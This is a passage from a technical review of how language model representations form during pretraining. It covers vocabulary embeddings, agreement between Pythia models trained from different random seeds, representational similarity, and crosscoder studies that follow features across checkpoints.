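In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) studied the vectors a model assigns to words before any layer processes them, and the corresponding output vectors. They applied RSA to 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B, comparing tables of distances between words with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of distances that are in the same order in both tables, minus the share that are in opposite orders.

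They first compared the models with outside information about English. For meaning, they used people's ratings of how similar two words are. For syntax, they built tables in which two words have distance 0 if they share a part of speech, a dictionary tag or a verb class, and distance 1 otherwise. In Pythia, the correlation with one set of similarity ratings came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. The correlation with each syntactic table peaked at around 15% of training and then settled somewhat lower. OLMo showed similar patterns, except that its correlation with parts of speech kept rising after the early jump.

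These dates don't depend on the last checkpoint, so the falling learning rate can't produce them by making late checkpoints alike. They are also some evidence of shared structure, because two separately trained models came to match the same outside reference. But this match guarantees little about how well the models agree with each other. Pythia's final correlation with ratings of similar words, such as "car" and "truck", was 0.56. Ignoring ties, the model and the ratings therefore order 78% of the comparisons the same way and 22% in opposite ways. If a second model with the same score differed from the ratings on a different 22%, the two models would disagree on 44% of the comparisons, and their correlation would be only 0.12.

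Papadimitriou and Prince also compared each checkpoint with the final one, dividing the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups by frequency. The top 100 settled fastest, well ahead of the next 100. Grammatical words such as "the" and "of" settled before nouns and verbs, but they are also more frequent, so the study can't separate the two effects. All words in a run have the same learning rate, so a falling rate alone doesn't explain the order. Frequent words receive more updates, but rare words changed more per occurrence.

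Less frequent words never fully lost the influence of their random starting vectors. For nouns, verbs and other content words, the distances between starting vectors still correlated with the final distances at more than 0.1. For the 100 most frequent words, the correlation was zero. A run with another random seed would start from unrelated vectors, so whatever the starting vectors contribute to the final geometry is specific to the run. Separate runs could agree on the most frequent words, but the zero correlation doesn't show that they do.

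The vectors also kept moving well after 20,000 steps, by which point the linguistic correlations had mostly levelled off. The word pairs that moved closest together after that were mainly rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos". Words of similar frequency gradually moved closer together throughout training. The broad structure of the vocabulary therefore appears early, while the vectors as a whole are still far from settled.

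### When early training leaves a lasting difference

Differences caused by early training data can persist through long training on language. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares a model trained only on ordinary text with models that first trained on formal symbolic data. After 108.6 billion tokens, the model that started with logical derivations was less similar to the text-only model, as measured by CKA, than the models that started with other symbolic data were. The gap was largest in the middle layers. Because the models had seen different data, the result doesn't show that random seeds alone would have such a lasting effect.

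## Models trained from different random seeds: when in training they agree

Finding out which parts of a model another run would also have developed requires comparing separate runs, not just comparing within one run. The cleanest test uses runs that share architecture, width, tokenizer, learning-rate schedule and training text, and differ only in their random seed. If the representations of two such runs are more similar at step 10,000 than at step 0, neither a difference in width nor common starting weights can explain the increase.

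The test still needs an untrained baseline. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), untrained models with different seeds had an average CKA of 0.674, so a score of 0.7 between trained models would be little evidence that training made them alike.

The falling learning rate can also raise the CKA between two runs, even if they already share exactly the same underlying geometry. Each run fluctuates separately while the rate is high, which lowers the score, and these fluctuations die down as the rate falls.

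### The PolyPythias runs

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more models at each of five Pythia sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) to make such comparisons possible. Including the original runs, each size has ten models, each with 154 checkpoints.

The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences themselves differ between runs, as well as their order. At step 1,000, each model has trained on only 0.7% of the training text, and models with different seeds have very little of that text in common. Any agreement at that point must therefore come mostly from statistics that hold throughout the Pile, not from shared passages. The same inference doesn't hold for the original Pythia models, which trained on the same text in the same order.

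Six extra 160M runs should separate the seed's effect on data order from its effect on starting weights, since three vary only the first and three only the second. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that some of the released checkpoints don't match this description. In one check, the first saved update had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the original run's, but it should have been close to 1 if the runs shared a data order.

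### Probes and the angle between checkpoints

Van der Wal and colleagues followed seven kinds of linguistic information through training, including parts of speech, named entities, sentiment and topic. At each checkpoint they trained a probe on a weighted mix of all layers, with a penalty that keeps the probe simple. They recorded three measures:

- Macro-F1 is the probe's F1 score, averaged over classes.
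- The codelength ratio measures how compactly the probe and its errors can describe the labels, relative to a probe on the untrained model. Lower values mean that the information is easier to extract.
- The subspace angle measures how far the probe's directions have turned since the previous checkpoint.

A probe has one direction per class, and together these directions span a subspace. If the columns of *Q*ₜ and *Q*ₜ₊₁ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspaces at two consecutive checkpoints, the angles φ between them satisfy

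$$\cos\varphi_i=\sigma_i\big(Q_t^{\top}Q_{t+1}\big)$$

where σᵢ is the *i*-th singular value. An angle of 0° means that the two probes read the same directions, and 90° that they read perpendicular ones.

Both probes come from the same run. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then fell to around 20° by the end. Macro-F1 and the codelength ratio began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off around step 10,000. The models therefore encode most of this information early, while the directions that represent it keep changing.

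The shape of the angle's curve partly reflects how the models were trained and how far apart the checkpoints are. The earliest checkpoints are only a few steps apart, so directions have little time to turn between them. Van der Wal and colleagues also note that the angle roughly follows the learning rate and peaks near the end of the warm-up, the initial period in which the rate increases.

The curves varied little between seeds, so the runs change at a similar pace, but they may not arrive at the same representation. Two runs could turn by 20° at every checkpoint and still encode parts of speech in unrelated ways. Measuring the angle between seeds wouldn't show whether their representations match, because each run has its own coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the rotations between the residual streams of nine Pythia-70M seeds looked random, and a sparse autoencoder from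 one seed failed on the others unless the rotation was corrected. Two runs with identical geometry could therefore have probe subspaces almost 90° apart.

The curves were also similar across model sizes. The average correlation between sizes was 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angle. However, each correlation covers all seven tasks, so differences between tasks contribute to it. If two models both score around 0.9 on parts of speech and around 0.5 on topics throughout training, their curves will correlate strongly even if they improve at different times. All sizes also share the shape of the learning-rate schedule, which could produce much of the agreement in the angle.

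### Two outlier runs

Two of the fifty training runs went wrong: seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both had sudden spikes in training loss, and they were the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size.

To find out when the problems began, van der Wal and colleagues described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size and the variance of their singular values. They fitted a hidden Markov model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. The stable runs passed through the states in the same order. The two outliers' weights became abnormal well before their accuracy did. These runs entered the third state too early, skipped the usual next state and later fell back to the first. The variance of their singular values grew and then collapsed as performance dropped.

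The time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the 410M runs. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because there are only ten runs and seed 4 seems to account for most of the variation. The method doesn't give an early warning, since reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The analysis also doesn't show whether a run that fails in this way ends up with a different geometry or a less accurate version of the usual one.

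### When predictions agree

Agreement between seeds is easier to measure on outputs, which don't depend on each run's coordinates. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular options, this is a fall from 77.5% identical answers to 62.5%. The researchers suspect that the early peak is an artefact, because all the models may start by choosing the same wrong answers.

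Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full predictions. For two models with next-token probabilities *p* and *q*, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

which is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they separate. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile, using five seeds of each PolyPythias size. Agreement changed in four phases.

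| Steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | every token is about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | tokens approach their overall frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | predictions begin to depend on context |
| 2,000 onwards | rises slowly in larger models, stays roughly level in the smallest | use of distant context improves, as induction heads form |

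In the third phase, the models move apart even though their loss falls throughout. This can happen because two models' predictions can both get closer to the truth while becoming less like each other. Suppose the true probabilities of three words in some context are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Two models that use only word frequencies both predict 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the divergence between them is 0, and the divergence of the truth from either is 0.83. Later, one predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The divergence of the truth from each model has fallen to 0.12, but the divergence between the models has risen to 0.22.

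The same reasoning suggests why larger models come to agree again after diverging. Models that predicted the true distribution exactly would agree exactly, and larger models get closer to it. The smallest models agreed about as much at the end of training as at the start, when they agreed only because none of them had learned anything.

The learning rate complicates this comparison too. The 410M models have the lowest rate of the five sizes, so their predictions may fluctuate less. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the three smallest sizes share a learning rate and still differ in how well their seeds agree, so the rate can't be the whole explanation. It could still contribute to the advantage of the 160M and 410M models. On the other hand, one of the five 410M seeds, seed 3, is an outlier and appears in four of the ten pairs. If its predictions are unusual, agreement among normal 410M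 runs is higher than the ten-pair average.

After step 256, agreement between models trained from different seeds stayed fairly high for frequent tokens but fell sharply for rare ones, where it ended below its starting level. Agreement also ended higher for function words such as "the" than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. This pattern resembles the order in which word vectors settle within a run. Here too, frequent words are often function words, but a regression that included both frequency and word class supported the same pattern.

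Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models with different seeds, agreement also fell and then slowly recovered. Those models have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so they can't be used to confirm the first two phases.

### The same phases in other architectures

Michaelov and colleagues compared models' predictions with simple statistics of the training text, rather than with those of models trained from other seeds. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints of transformer, Mamba and RWKV models. At each checkpoint, they predicted the model's log-probability for a word from the word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words (5-gram probability), and its similarity in meaning to the context.

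In the first phase, predictions come to depend strongly on frequency. In the second, they depend less on frequency and more on 5-gram probability. In the third, both influences begin to stabilise. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in log-probabilities, depending on the model. They still explained at least half at the end of training, even in the largest models.

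The phases appeared in all three architectures, in two training datasets and in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier, but in one set of GPT-2 models, the smaller models did so earlier. Larger models also moved further from predictions based on frequency.

These results fit the KL measurements. In all the runs, predictions first approach the same word frequencies, which makes them more similar across runs. The runs then learn to use context, which at first makes their predictions less similar. Runs can therefore pass through the same phases even as their agreement falls. This fall is also compatible with the high correlation that Michaelov and colleagues found across seeds and architectures, because correlation doesn't capture some differences between predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues note that two models that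 use only word frequencies would correlate almost perfectly even if one were much more confident than the other.

### Similar outputs with different representations

Models with similar outputs don't necessarily have similar internal representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) examine models that, like most language models, score each word by the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. If two such models have exactly the same outputs, an invertible linear map connects their context vectors, provided that the vectors span the whole space. But they prove that this guarantee fails when the outputs are only almost the same, however small the KL divergence between them.

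For example, suppose the next word is always *cat*, *dog*, *Paris* or *Rome*. In one model, the word vectors have length ρ and point right, up, left and down, in that order. Each context vector has length 1 and points towards the correct word. A second model is identical, except that *dog* and *Paris* have swapped places. When the correct word is *cat*, both models give it a score of ρ. The only difference is that the first model gives *dog* 0 and *Paris* −ρ, while the second gives *dog* −ρ and *Paris* 0.

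With ρ = 2, the KL divergence between the models is 0.18. With ρ = 10, both models give the correct word a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence is 0.0005. Each model's context vectors are the same at both values of ρ, but they don't match the other model's. The vectors for *cat* and *Paris* add up to zero in the first model but not in the second, so no linear map can turn the first model's vectors into the second's. CKA is 0.5, the lowest possible score for any assignment of the four words to these positions.

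The example depends on the models being nearly certain of the next word. In ordinary text many continuations are plausible, and models that match all of their probabilities have less freedom to represent them differently. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance based on log-probabilities, which gives weight even to very unlikely words, and prove that models close to each other by this distance do have similar representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

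Two models can also produce different outputs when their context vectors are identical and the CKA between them is therefore 1. Suppose the second model's word vectors are twice as long as the first's. Scores of 2 and 0 for two words then become 4 and 0, so the probability of the preferred word rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The KL divergence between the two output distributions is 0.13.

Models that produce similar outputs can still differ in ways that affect what they learn later. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, identical except for their seeds, on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The final losses were all within 5% of each other. They then trained each model on the new task of calculating angles between pairs of cities, using examples within the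 Americas or within the rest of the world. On examples that combined the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across the models.

They next tried to improve two weak models by training them to imitate a strong one. Imitating its outputs left accuracy at 0.07, while imitating its activations at the fifth of six layers raised it to 0.28 and 0.27. But output imitation increased the share of top predictions that matched the strong model's only from 0.81 to between 0.83 and 0.84, so the experiment doesn't show how a closer match in outputs would have affected accuracy.

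Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment with the PolyPythias models, using questions that require combining two facts. Making the weakest 160M seed imitate a strong seed's activations at layer 10 raised its score from 0.222 to 0.403. Holding it near its own original activations gave 0.256, so most of the gain came from the other model's representation. The two seeds must differ in some way that matters for this task, despite having the same training recipe.

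### Comparing the activations of different seeds

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, directly compared activations from different seeds at 29 checkpoints of all five PolyPythias sizes to test whether individual coordinates of the residual stream recur across runs. For each coordinate in one model, they found the coordinate in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with it on a set of sentences, then measured that pair's correlation on other sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's coordinates. Rotation preserves the distances between activations, so any higher correlation with the original coordinates must come from the choice of axes.

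At step 0, the advantage was 0.003 on average and not significant. It rose to 0.014 by the end of training, mostly after about step 30,000. This form of agreement therefore appears much later than the linguistic information that probes detect. It is also weak. For two fully trained 160M models, the average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.30, and most of that correlation remained after rotation.

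The random-looking rotations between Pythia-70M seeds are compatible with this result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* measured how far each rotation was from leaving the coordinates in place, and just reordering 512 coordinates moves them about as far as a random rotation does. De Varda and colleagues' matching procedure allows for reordering, so it can find axes that recur in a different order.

The late increase may not be specific to the axes, though. If the two models' representations became more similar overall, or fluctuated less as the learning rate fell, correlations could rise both with and without rotation, and the gap between the two correlations could also widen. Measuring overall geometry with RSA or neighbour overlap at the same checkpoints, with the untrained models as a baseline, would show how much of the increase these general changes explain.

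### Beyond 410 million parameters

Computing costs limited PolyPythias to models of at most 410 million parameters, so conclusions about larger models rely on indirect evidence. The strongest evidence comes from model outputs, which show the same behavioural phases in models of up to 12 billion parameters. However, that comparison includes only one seed for each Pythia model above 410 million parameters, so it can't establish whether two large models with different seeds agree, only that larger models follow a similar course.

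Trends across the smaller sizes suggest that larger models agree more. Predictions reconverge faster in larger models, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention heads develop at more similar times across architectures when both models are larger. Neither trend is a measure of whether the models' representations have the same geometry.

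Other results suggest that these trends may not hold for larger models. Both outliers occurred at the largest size, 410M, and the remaining 410M runs also varied more than smaller ones in when their weights changed state. Late in training, the four smaller sizes lost accuracy on some tasks while the 410M models didn't, so small models may be a poor guide to how large ones behave late in training. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten Llama-2-7B models trained from different seeds, with 21 intermediate checkpoints each. Those checkpoints could allow a direct test, but the developers haven't released them.

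## Features followed across checkpoints with a shared dictionary

Similarity scores between checkpoints or seeds show when representations change, but not which features appear, fade or change direction. To follow individual features, researchers need dictionaries whose latents correspond from one checkpoint to the next. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint doesn't provide this, since even two dictionaries trained on the same model share only some of their latents. Features can also rotate during training, which makes them harder to match. If a feature's direction at step 2,000 is nearly perpendicular to its direction at step 512, a researcher comparing directions would mistake it for two features, one that disappeared and one that appeared.

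### One code and several decoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching because it describes all checkpoints with the same latents. It takes the activation vectors *x*_c that every checkpoint *c* produces for the same token, combines them into one code *f*, and rebuilds each vector with that checkpoint's own decoder:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c}W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{c}\,x_c+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{c}\,f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{c}$$

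Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, train it to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\sum_c\lVert x_c-\hat x_c\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{c}\rVert_2$$

where *f*ᵢ is the activation of latent *i* and the vector *W*_dec,*i* is its direction at checkpoint *c*. Each latent has the same activation at every checkpoint, but its direction and the length of that direction can change. The penalty includes this length, called the decoder norm, because otherwise the crosscoder could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoders to compensate.

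A latent's decoder norm at each checkpoint indicates whether the feature is present there. Suppose a model encodes "plural noun" at a late checkpoint but not at an early one. If the plural-noun latent had a nonzero decoder at the early checkpoint, it would increase the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, so training shrinks that decoder towards zero. For two checkpoints, researchers often report the relative decoder norm, which is the late norm divided by the sum of the two norms. A value of 0 suggests that the feature exists only at the early checkpoint, 1 that it exists only at the late one, and 0.5 that it is equally present at both.

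### How a shared feature can look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can also shrink a latent's decoder vector to zero at a checkpoint where the feature is present but weak. Suppose the feature contributes a vector of length *s* at some checkpoint, and the latent's reconstruction of it has length *d*. If nothing else overlaps with the feature, the loss at that checkpoint is (*s* − *d*)² + λ*d*. This loss is lowest at *d* = *s* − λ/2, or at *d* = 0 if *s* is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature with length 0.4 at the early checkpoint and 2 at the late one is reconstructed with lengths 0 and 1.5. The relative decoder norm is then 1, although the early checkpoint has 17% of the feature's total length across the two checkpoints.

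The loss is also no lower for one shared latent than for two exclusive ones. A latent with activation 1 and a decoder norm of 1 at both checkpoints adds 2λ to the loss. Two latents with the same activation, one with a decoder only for the early checkpoint and the other only for the late one, also add 2λ in total and reconstruct the vectors equally well. Sharing is better only because it leaves room in the dictionary for other features, which matters less as the dictionary grows.

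In 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues addressed sparsity artefacts in crosscoders that compare a model before and after chat training. A TopK limit on the number of active latents could reduce the duplication. It would favour sharing because a pair of exclusive latents would count as two towards the limit, while a shared latent would count as one.

### Subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Pythia-1B. They chose checkpoints where the model's activations and its accuracy on subject–verb agreement changed most. Accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. Their main crosscoder covers the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, which are steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000 (the final model) by their count of 2 million tokens per step.

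To find the latents that matter for agreement, they measured indirect effects. A prompt such as "The octopi" has a correct continuation, "have", and a wrong one, "has". The researchers compute

$$m=\ln p(\text{wrong})-\ln p(\text{correct})$$

with and without a latent, and the increase in *m* when they set the latent to zero is its indirect effect (IE). For example, if the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, *m* is −1.1. If both probabilities become 0.4 without the latent, *m* is 0 and the indirect effect is 1.1. Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

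$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

Latent 1067 fires on the word piece "ans", as in "vans", and has the values (0.53, 0.33, 0.15). Its effect on agreement at 4 billion tokens was therefore 62% of its effect at 1 billion, and by the end of training it was 28%. The three values don't show how large the effects were, or whether the latent helped or hurt, because the formula divides by the total and ignores the sign.

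Two other crosscoders help show when this feature developed. In the one for 128 million and 1 billion tokens, a latent for the same ending had 92% of its effect at the later checkpoint, so it gained nearly all of its importance between steps 64 and 512. In the one for 1 and 4 billion tokens, a similar latent had 37% of its effect at the later checkpoint. The three latents come from separate dictionaries, and only their descriptions suggest that they represent the same feature.

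| What the latent fires on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
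| Line breaks | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on detectors of single tokens and later on detectors of grammatical classes. New latents continue to gain importance after accuracy has levelled off. The annotators described the latents without seeing their relative indirect effects, so the expected order could not influence the descriptions. But the descriptions cover only the ten most important latents at each checkpoint, and several of those had no clear function. Simple detectors can also become important late, as the latents for line breaks did.

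### What the causal check can detect

Bayazit and colleagues checked the gradient estimates by removing the ten most important latents one at a time and comparing the damage at two checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the ratio of the damage at the two checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. The correlation with the decoder norm was lowest between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, at 0.316 on one agreement task. In OLMo-1B, the average correlations were 0.952 for the indirect effect and 0.843 for the decoder norm.

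The relative indirect effect is therefore a better guide to a latent's importance for a task. However, it can't detect a feature at a checkpoint where the sparsity penalty has wrongly set the latent's decoder to zero. Removing a latent subtracts its activation times its decoder at that checkpoint, so with a zero decoder, removal changes nothing, and the estimate and the check both give an effect of zero.

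The dictionary also fits the final model worst, so the list of late features is probably the least complete. Replacing the original activations with reconstructions from the three-checkpoint crosscoder raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end of training.

The order of features was less clear in OLMo-1B, which the researchers followed from 4 billion to 3 trillion training tokens. Detectors of plural nouns for jobs and personal attributes mattered only from 33 billion tokens onwards, which fits the shift towards grammatical classes. But OLMo-1B also kept more of its simple detectors. A latent for nouns formed from verbs was important there only at 4 billion tokens, while a latent with nearly the same description became important late in Pythia-1B.

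### When most features form

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) covered training much more densely, with 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Twenty of the 32 come before step 10,000. The middle-layer dictionaries had up to 98,304 latents for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

They found two main kinds of latents. Some exist in the untrained model, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Others begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later points. Most of the latents that form during training are present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. A latent that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, so most of these latents last for nearly all the remaining training.

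Around step 1,000, most latents also rotate until they are almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. They rotate more slowly after that, and their final directions still resemble the ones they had just after this change. A probe or steering vector taken from step 512 would therefore be nearly useless at step 2,000, even for a feature that exists at both steps.

More complex features tend to form later, although the relationship is weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 latents. The ratings correlated with the step at which each latent peaked (r = 0.31), explaining about 10% of the variation. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that respond to repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

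To reduce the artefacts of the sparsity penalty λ*d*, Ge and colleagues replaced it with one based on λ tanh(*d*), which levels off for large contributions. In the earlier example with λ = 1, the feature with strength 2 would keep a length of about 1.96 instead of 1.5. The feature with strength 0.4 would still disappear, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. The risk of losing features this way seems small at the settings they used. With their λ of 0.3, a rare feature would disappear only if its contribution was shorter than about 0.15, while the activation vectors of the 160M model have an average length of about 28. However, the penalty is higher for latents that fire often.

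They also checked the decoder norm against a measure that doesn't use the decoders. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes on the original activations to predict whether a latent fires. Across checkpoints, the probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the latent's decoder norm. A feature hidden by the penalty would have a small norm but a low probe error, so this result suggests that such cases are uncommon. It is stronger evidence against the artefact than removing latents, though an average can't rule out the artefact for any single latent.

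### From word statistics to features

Ge and colleagues propose that training has a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase. The loss falls fastest before most features form, which they attribute to the model learning simple word statistics. During that period, the model's predictions quickly approach the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and the loss approaches the lowest value a model could reach from those statistics alone.

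The second piece of evidence comes from how the latents share the available dimensions. For latent *i* at one checkpoint, Ge and colleagues compute

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where *W*ᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and the hat marks the same direction scaled to length 1. A latent at right angles to all others has *D* = 1, and two identical latents have ½ each. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each has 0.4, so the total is 2. The total thus shows how fully the latents use the space. It fell and then rose around the turning point, and reached about 70% of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the compression of the initial features to make room for new ones.

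The timing fits the changes in predictions that Fehlauer and colleagues found between seeds. It doesn't show that models stop learning statistics when features form. Simple statistics still explained much of the variation in the predictions of Michaelov and colleagues' fully trained models. The turning point also comes shortly before the learning rate peaks at step 1,430, which could contribute to the large change in direction.

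The choice of checkpoints may also influence the results. A dictionary holds a limited number of features, and one that exists only from step 16 to step 256 reduces the error at just 5 of the 32 checkpoints. A crosscoder might leave it out in favour of a later feature that lasts longer. However, the crosscoder explained about as much variance at each checkpoint as a separate sparse autoencoder did, so it probably doesn't miss much of the early structure.

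The same pattern appeared in two more seeds of Pythia-160M and in a GPT-2 model, again with a turning point near step 1,000. Ge and colleagues did not match latents between these models, so the similar timing does not show that the models share features.

*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports that categories of meaning emerge at thresholds, in model size as well as in training time. The thresholds in model size could come from the dictionaries instead of the models.

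### A crosscoder for output vectors

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to weights instead of activations. It follows each token's unembedding vector through 32 checkpoints, so a latent represents a group of tokens whose unembedding vectors share a direction. Because this version needs no text, it covers the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens.

In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the output vectors reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. This window comes from combining six measures of change, such as how far the decoder directions rotate, and comparing the result with versions in which each measure was shifted in time. In OLMo-2-7B the peak came at a similar fraction of training but was not significant (*p* = 0.12). Probes on the output vectors of Pythia-160M could distinguish all 35 tested categories of words, such as nouns for animals, by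 step 1,000.

The output vectors develop late, which affects how we date features. By step 512, a probe on the final hidden state of Pythia-6.9B could identify almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between verb forms at chance level. A feature can therefore be present before it affects predictions. Bayazit and colleagues measure indirect effects through the model's predictions, and their checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is also step 512, so a latent with no effect at that checkpoint may already encode its feature.

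He and colleagues also trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. Raising this rate from a quarter to four times its normal value moved the median peak of the latents from step 128 to step 32. Halving the warm-up had no visible effect on the peak. The final losses were within 0.06 of each other. When features form therefore depends partly on the training settings, at least for output vectors in small models.

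The choice of checkpoints can change how many features seem to fade. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the latents decayed early. When the researchers left out all checkpoints before step 256, the share was 0.02%. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since a dictionary can't contain features that vanished before its first checkpoint. Even so, nearly all the early decay in the output vectors depends on the first few hundred steps.

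### Dictionaries trained one after another

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint but start each from the weights of the previous one. Their method, SAE-Track, relies on activations changing little between nearby checkpoints, so a latent should keep its meaning after a short period of further training. They used it mainly on Pythia-410M.

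Some latents kept their meaning, such as one that fires on the same word throughout training. Others shifted from one meaning to another. The rest began as noise and gradually came to represent a group of related inputs. Latents for single tokens were mostly present from the start, while those for broader concepts formed later, which resembles the order in the crosscoder studies.

To measure how well formed a feature is, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activate a latent most strongly in the final model. At each checkpoint, they compared the average cosine similarity between these inputs' activations with the average for random inputs. The difference rose gradually for most concepts. Because they chose the inputs using the final model, the measure favours features that exist at the end and would miss one that was clear at step 5,000 but gone by step 143,000.

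Many latents continued to rotate after their meaning had settled. The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues show a similar slow rotation, so retraining the dictionaries is unlikely to be the only cause. Whether latents keep their meaning across checkpoints is less certain. The training loss does not tie a latent to its predecessor, and later dictionaries can be trained for less than a twentieth of the usual steps, so a latent could stay near its starting direction because it had little time to move. Xu and colleagues report control experiments in which the convergence of features did not depend on the method alone.

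### Splitting and merging during training

The evidence for splitting and merging is weaker than the evidence that features form, rotate and fade.

| Change | Documented example | Study | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | the detector of "ans" has 28% of its early effect by the end | Bayazit and colleagues | the model still encodes the ending but uses it less |
| Rotating | directions before and after step 1,000 are almost perpendicular | Ge and colleagues | the high learning rate adds to the movement |
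| Changing meaning | a latent moves from one token to another | Xu and colleagues | the dictionary reassigned the latent |
| Splitting | three latents respond to repeated text, each in its own period | Ge and colleagues | the dictionary divided one lasting feature |
| Merging | detectors for single languages give way to multilingual ones | Bayazit and colleagues | both kinds exist side by side |

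Latents 66688, 53542 and 42307 in the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M are the clearest case of splitting. All three fire on long passages with repeated text, but during separate periods of training, and each appears and disappears abruptly. At any checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represents the concept. Larger dictionaries split the concept among more latents. We would expect this if the loss were nearly the same for one latent shared across checkpoints as for several that are active at different times, so the splitting doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost a feature three times.

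Ge and colleagues suggest that the inputs that activate the feature change slightly during training. Such a change could also produce a split. If a feature responds to both repeated words and repeated code at step 5,000 but only to repeated code at step 100,000, a single latent with the same activations at both checkpoints can't describe it well. The feature's gradual change then appears in the dictionary as one latent replacing another.

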